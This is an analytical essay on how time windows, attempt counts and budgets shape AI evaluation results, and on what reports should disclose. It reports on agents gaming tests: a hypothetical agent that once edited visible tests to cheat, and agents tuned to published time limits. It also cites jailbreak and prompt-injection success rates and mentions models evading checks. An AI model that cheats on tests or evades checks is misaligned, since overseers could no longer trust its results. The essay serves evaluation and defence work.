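Developers can fairly object that unlimited exposure makes any system look unsafe. If each attempt has even a slight chance of success, the probability of at least one success approaches 100 percent as the number of attempts grows. A test that every system fails can't help anyone choose between them. Gray Swan's stronger attacker came close to producing that result, breaking at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model in the table, even with probes. The share of successful attempts still varied between models, from 12.8 to 34.1 percent.

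Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker has many attempts and trains on the same scenarios that it later attacks. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each attempt increases the chance that someone will notice them. Detection can matter a great deal. If each failed attempt leads to a permanent block with probability d, then

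probability that the attacker ever succeeds = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1 percent and d at 5 percent, the attacker's chance of success is 17 percent, however many attempts they want to make. This holds only if the block lasts. An attacker who could start again with ten new identities, each with the same chance, would succeed 84 percent of the time.

Detection helps less when an attacker can reach many users at once. Anthropic points out that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes. In Gray Swan's 37-scenario benchmark, five of 7,124 attempts (0.07 percent) on Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, a thousand independent attempts would have a 50 percent chance of at least one success. Copies of one email aren't independent, since they may nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. Even so, a test with one attempt per scenario would be too small to represent such a campaign.

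A tester can also set the exposure by the attacker's budget. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. None of the attacks tried worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and no universal jailbreak was found for either below an estimated $14,000. A company can learn more from these estimates than from a statement that all models can be broken, though $14,000 wouldn't deter a well-funded group.

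For cyber tasks, the security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March tests, proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1 percent of runs that cost $1 each, 30 percent of runs that cost $10, and 40 percent of runs that cost $60. The cost per success is then $100, $33 and $150, respectively. The $10 limit is the most efficient, so it is suitable for estimating what a criminal attacking many similar targets would do. But the agent may solve some tasks only in the $60 runs, and an attacker who cares about one particular target would pay for them. A test meant to rule out a dangerous capability should therefore use the largest budget that a plausible attacker could afford.

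For accidents, the period of exposure should be based on the planned deployment. Suppose a company plans to run 50 agents for 2,000 hours each in a year, a total of 100,000 hours, and can tolerate five minor failures in that time, or one per 20,000 hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, it would need 60,000 hours of similar work without a failure, more than half of the year's planned total. Few companies would test for that long before deployment. They could first deploy the agents on tasks where a failure does little harm and add those hours to the record, as long as they don't count them as evidence about harder tasks.

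## Checking a result and disclosing its window

A reviewer with time-stamped logs can often check how much a result depends on its measurement window without rerunning the system. Suppose a company sells agent A, which fixes software faults, and tests it against a rival, agent B. Each agent gets the same list of faults and eight hours of wall-clock time. The company reports that A fixes 12 faults an hour and B fixes 9. The logs show how many faults each agent fixed in each hour.

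| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 15 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 72 |
| B | 13 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 76 |

The company took its figures from hours 3 to 6, when A fixed 48 faults and B fixed 36.

### Recomputing the rate

The reviewer moves the window earlier and later, and then changes its length.

| Window | Faults per hour, A | Faults per hour, B |
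|---|---|---|
| Hours 3–6, as reported | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Hours 2–5 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Hours 4–7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Hours 1–4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| Hours 5–8 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Hours 1–8 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The company reported the four-hour window in which A did best, out of five possible windows. A also leads when that window moves an hour in either direction, but B leads in the first four hours, in the last four, and over the whole run.

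The company may have had a good reason for its choice of window, so the reviewer has to find out why A's rate changed. If A spent most of the first hour reading the program and the last two rechecking its own fixes, the eight-hour rates are the right ones, because a customer who gives an agent a day's work pays for those hours too. If A's test machine was still installing software in the first hour, leaving that hour out for both agents is fair.

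The reviewer should also count the runs that ended at a time limit. In this test each agent had at most 20 minutes per fault. A reached that limit on 2 of its 85 attempts and B on 5 of 98, too few to matter much. In a test that reports a success rate, timeouts can leave the ranking open. Suppose one agent scores 60 percent with 2 percent of its runs cut off, and another scores 52 percent with 20 percent cut off. If more time could change only the runs that were cut off, the first agent would score between 60 and 62 percent and the second between 52 and 72. (An agent that plans around the stated limit, as Opus 5.5 does, could gain more than this.)

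Comparing wall-clock time with working time shows whether one system waited longer than the other. Rate limits delayed A for 10 of its 480 minutes and B for 50. Per hour of working time, A fixed 9.2 faults and B fixed 10.6, so wall-clock rates understate B's speed more than A's.

Readers need to know how an evaluator scored a provider's faults, because some evaluators count them as wrong answers. Epoch AI, a research group, ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, through different companies' services. It retried each failed request up to three times before marking the question as failed. Rate-limit errors substantially lowered the scores of some services, and a few responses timed out after 10 minutes. For the scores it normally publishes, Epoch AI makes sure that no errors remain, except in extreme cases.

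Missing runs also need to be checked and disclosed. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified because of trouble with the test infrastructure. If a model solved 70 percent of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8 to 71.4 percent.

### Picking the best window

A tester who chooses the window after seeing the results can report a high rate that is due to chance alone. For example, if events arrive at random at an average of 10 an hour all day, the busiest of the 24 hours will almost always have more than 10, so reporting only that hour overstates the average rate.

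The number of events in such an hour follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. A single hour has a 95.1 percent chance of containing 15 events or fewer, so the chance that all 24 hours do is 0.951^24, or about 30 percent. For 16 events or fewer, the chance is 97.3 percent for one hour and about 52 percent for all 24. The busiest of the 24 hours will therefore typically have about 16 events.

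| What the tester reports | Typical rate per hour |
|---|---|
| Average of the whole day | 10 |
| Busiest of the 24 clock hours | 16 |
| Busiest 60 minutes, starting at any moment | 19 |
| Quietest of the 24 clock hours | 4 or 5 |

A company could advertise 60 percent higher throughput than an equally fast rival by comparing its own busiest hour with the rival's average. When the measurement counts failures, reporting only the hour with the fewest would make the system look about twice as safe as it is.

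Choosing the busiest window inflates the result less when windows are longer. With 24 whole days to choose from, the average day has 240 events and the busiest typically has about 270, only 12 percent more.

The reviewer should ask whether the tester fixed the window before seeing the results. A dated plan is good evidence, and so is a time limit built into a public benchmark. If the tester had to change the window afterwards, for example because a machine crashed, the report should give the results for both the planned and the changed window. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), similarly recommends that evaluators who refine their procedure as they go should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

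If nobody wrote a plan, new data can settle whether the result was luck. A tester who finds that 3 p.m. was the busiest hour on Monday can measure the same hour on Tuesday. If Monday's result was luck, Tuesday's count will be 10 on average.

### How long the window has to be

When events are random and independent, a count of N has a standard deviation of about √N. A count of 100 is uncertain by about 10, or 10 percent, and a count of 10 by about 3.2, or 32 percent. The tester needs a window four times as long to halve the percentage.

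The standard deviation of the difference between two counts is the square root of their sum. In the four hours that the company reported, A fixed 48 faults and B fixed 36, so the difference is 12 and its standard deviation is √(48 + 36) = 9.2. By a common rule, the difference should be at least two standard deviations, or about 18 faults here. The claim would fail this test even if the company had chosen those four hours in advance.

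With rates r1 and r2 and a window of length T for each system, the expected difference is (r1 − r2)T and its standard deviation is √((r1 + r2)T). Setting the difference to two standard deviations gives

shortest window T = 4(r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

For rates of 12 and 9 faults an hour, T is 4 × 21/9 = 9.3 hours for each agent. This is a minimum, because even if those were the true rates, the measured difference would fall short of two standard deviations in about half of tests that long. For an 80 percent chance of reaching two standard deviations, the tester would need about 18 hours per agent.

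The √N rule overstates the variation in work that arrives at regular intervals, such as the tokens of a single answer, and understates it for events that come in groups. If one bug causes failures in batches of five, the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2, times what the rule gives. As a rough check, the variance of the hourly counts in the logs should be close to their mean if events arrive at random. B's hourly counts have a variance of 7.7 and a mean of 9.5, so the rule seems reasonable for B.

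Success rates have a similar problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation of that score was above 1.5 points even when they set the models to always choose the most likely token.

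When single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about as large as many reported improvements. Averaging five runs of each agent reduces this to 0.95 points, just small enough to support a 2-point gain. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed. Many evaluators don't test whether a difference could be due to chance, and *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the frequent flaws that audits have found in widely used agent benchmarks.

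### Warning signs when there are no logs

Most published results come without logs. A reviewer can still look for these signs that the window may have produced the result:

- The report gives a rate per day or per year from a much shorter test.
- It gives a "peak" or "up to" figure without a sustained rate.
- The window starts or ends at an odd time, such as minutes 13 to 47, and nobody explains why.
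- The compared systems had different time limits, or the tester changed the limit just as the score improved.
- Several systems score exactly zero, and the report doesn't give the number of timeouts.
- The percentages leave out unfinished or uncertain runs.
- The report claims "no failures" without the number of hours or attempts.

Readers can sometimes work out the window from the published figures. If a company claims 1,440 fixes a day and mentions elsewhere that the agent fixed 60 faults, the test lasted 60/1,440 of a day, or one hour. A count of 60 has a 95 percent range of about 45 to 76, so the daily figure could be between 1,070 and 1,810, even if the agent could keep up that hour's pace all day.

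When the arithmetic doesn't work, the reviewer can ask the company for the count and the length of the window, both of which it must have if it measured a rate.

### What a report should state

The table lists what a reader needs, with the entries for the test of agents A and B.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Number of faults an agent fixes in an eight-hour day |
| Unit of work | One fault fixed, confirmed by tests that the agent can't see |
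| Start of the window | The harness sends the first instruction to an agent on a machine that is ready |
| End of the window | Eight hours later; later fixes don't count |
| Warm-up and discarded data | None left out |
| Clock | Wall-clock time |
| Waiting | Included: 10 minutes for A, 50 for B |
| Retries | The harness resends rejected requests; the agent gets one attempt per fault |
| Timeouts | Counted as not fixed: 2 of 85 attempts for A, 5 of 98 for B |
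| Limits stated to the agent | Eight hours in all, 20 minutes per fault |
| Time used | Eight hours by each agent |
| Result | A 72 faults (9.0 an hour), B 76 (9.5 an hour) |
| Precision | One run each; a difference of 4 faults, with a standard deviation of 12 |
| Other windows | Hours 3–6: A 12.0 an hour, B 9.0. Working time: A 9.2, B 10.6 |
| Date of the choice | Eight hours: a week before the runs. Hours 3–6: after the runs |
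| Safety exposure | A could have cheated by editing visible tests in 40 attempts and never did; B could have in 50 and did once |

The results in this table don't show that either agent is faster, or that the two differ in safety. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of cheating is about 7.5 percent for A and 9.4 percent for B, so the single incident is weak evidence about which agent cheats more often.

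The report should state both the time allowed and the time used, because an agent told that it has eight hours may stop after two. OWE-Bench already reports the time used beside its scores. Results for a second window let readers see whether the choice of window matters, as the FCC's burst and sustained speeds did. The second window should be a reasonable alternative to the first. Adding results for hours 1 to 7 would give readers almost no new information, because that window is so similar to the full eight hours.

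Software can fill in much of the list. *Caleta* (Fisa, 2026) describes a program that runs a language model on a local computer and reports its speed. The program starts timing when it sends the request, measures writing speed from the first piece of text to the last, and records start-up time separately. It includes failed requests in the report but not in the averages, and leaves missing measurements blank instead of recording them as zeros.

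Fisa tested a small model on one Windows computer. Over 15 requests, the median time to first token was 18 milliseconds and the median writing speed was 54.4 tokens a second. At that speed, the wait is about as long as writing one token takes, so starting the window at the request or at the first token makes almost no difference. Readers can work this out because the report gives both numbers. The wait may be longer in ordinary use, since Fisa warns that repeating an identical prompt can let the software reuse earlier work.

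### What current standards ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's list of updates shows no final version by early December.

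The Box Commons, an organisation that wants independent certification of AI agents, praises the draft's treatment of limits on tokens, time and cost, and of the conditions for stopping an open-ended task, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) refers to the draft's guidance on the number of trials per question, on uncertainty, and on testing how sensitive a result is to the settings. The draft also suggests publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, transcripts of the runs. If the transcripts had time stamps, a reviewer could use them to do most of the checks above.

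The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and require repeated runs, which the draft treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study of 14 models, they ran each task five times. Repeated runs can distinguish an agent that fails the same 30 percent of tasks every time from one that fails a different 30 percent each time. Both have the same average score, but a customer can plan around only the first agent's failures. Their comment quotes the definition of reliability in an earlier NIST document, which requires performance "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". By that definition, a claim that an agent is reliable is incomplete unless it states the measurement window.

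*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting the tests that AI companies run on their models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025. It covers how clearly a company reports a test, not the quality of the test itself.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) fills in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for a benchmark of scientific tasks. It describes three parts of the checklist: whether the tasks are valid, whether the scoring is valid, and how the evaluators report the benchmark. Under reporting, it lists its released code and data, its limitations, the variation between runs, and its baselines.

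The European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. External validity means the result carries over from the test to real conditions.

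| Standard | Items that bear on the window |
|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, first draft | Limits on tokens, time and cost; stopping conditions; number of trials; uncertainty; sensitivity to settings |
| STREAM, version 1 | Number of runs; uncertainty; results under other conditions; whether the company registered in advance what would disprove its conclusions |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Validity of tasks and scoring; reporting, including variation between runs in the example above |
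| EU code, safety and security chapter | Internal and external validity; reproducibility |

STREAM's summary checklist doesn't mention a time limit or a clock. A company could report them under the item on elicitation, which covers the techniques used to get the model's best performance, but it could also satisfy every item in the summary without reporting them. The only length of time listed in the summary is how long the company had to interpret the results before releasing the model, which doesn't help a reader judge whether the model had enough time in the test.

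The EU code's requirement of reproducibility is broader. Another laboratory can't repeat a timed test without knowing the time limit, which clock was used and the rule for retries, so a company that takes the requirement seriously would have to record all three. It may not have to publish them, since it could give the details only to a regulator.

The guide from the network of government bodies excludes agents, tests in which people attack safeguards, and trials of how much AI helps people. Time matters most in these tests. For agents and for trials with people, the guide refers evaluators to other documents. NIST has since begun work on the trials, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a new draft until 22 February 2027. Evaluators who want reports of such trials to include when participants finish each step can still ask for this.

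The EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 researchers and others, runs Evaluation Cards, a public website that collects results from many sources. The coalition asks contributors to document the harness and, for agents, the evaluation plan and limits. It treats every blank field as "a claim not made". This seems a good rule for the time window too, so readers shouldn't assume a generous limit when a report gives none.

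*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of tests for AI research agents, also notes that resources and repeated attempts affect results, and recommends stating the conditions under which a result applies.

### System cards against the list

AI companies usually publish their safety tests in a system card, also called a model report. McCaslin and colleagues noted when they proposed STREAM in 2025 that these reports often left out basic details about their methods.

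Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 discloses exposure well. It gives the number of attempts and scenarios in its prompt injection tests, and the number of hours and requests in the outside search for a universal jailbreak, so a reader can calculate upper bounds. The results after 1, 10 and 15 attempts amount to three windows for the same test.

The card's rate of incidents per monitored response is harder to interpret without the number of responses in a typical task and the number in which the model had a reason to evade a check.

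The results Mowshowitz quotes from the biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2 include the 16-hour limit and the number of participants, but they cover only one length of trial. The times when each team reached its main milestones would have provided results for shorter windows with little extra work.

### What disclosure costs

The tester already knows most of the entries in the list and can report each in a sentence. Recomputing a rate for another stretch of the same log also takes little effort. Repeated runs and tests under a second time limit take much more effort. The tester can't always replace the second test with results from a single long run, because some agents pace themselves by the limit they are told.

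Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and each costs $10 to run. One pass costs $1,000, and a second pass at half the time limit adds about $500 if cost rises in proportion to time. Five full passes cost $5,000. A government or a large company can easily afford this, but a university group might not, especially if each task costs $100 or more. The guide from the network of government bodies calls it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

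A cheap compromise is to rerun a random 25 of the 100 tasks at half the limit, which would cost about $125. If the shorter limit turned 20 of the 100 tasks from passes into failures, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it affected only five, the sample would have a 23 percent chance of missing all five. The sample can therefore detect an effect that could overturn a large lead, but it might miss one that matters only when results are close.

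Developers can also tune their agents to a published limit. If every test stops at 30 minutes, a developer can set its agent to submit whatever it has at minute 29. This raises the score and helps customers with a 30-minute deadline, but it doesn't make the agent better at the work for anyone else. The problem is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people make it their target. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST warns of it in NIST AI 200-2, a draft on designing evaluations published in August (NIST, 2026).

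Testers could reduce this tuning by publishing the rule for choosing the time limit before the runs and the limit itself afterward. For example, they could draw a limit at random between 20 and 60 minutes for each task, tell the agent the limit when the task starts, and give all competing agents the same limits. A developer could still train an agent to use its time well, which is a real skill, but couldn't tune it to a limit known in advance. Keeping the limit secret even after the test would also prevent some tuning, but readers would be unable to interpret the score.

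For tests whose details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the public report. A company could handle a secret time limit the same way. This works only if the independent body sees the limit, the logs and the other windows the company tried.

Companies may ignore a form with 16 entries. If a report has room for only one line about time, it should give the count, the length of the window and the type of clock, as in "72 faults fixed in 8 hours of wall-clock time". A reader can calculate both the rate and a rough margin of error from that line, but can't calculate the margin of error from "9 faults an hour" alone.
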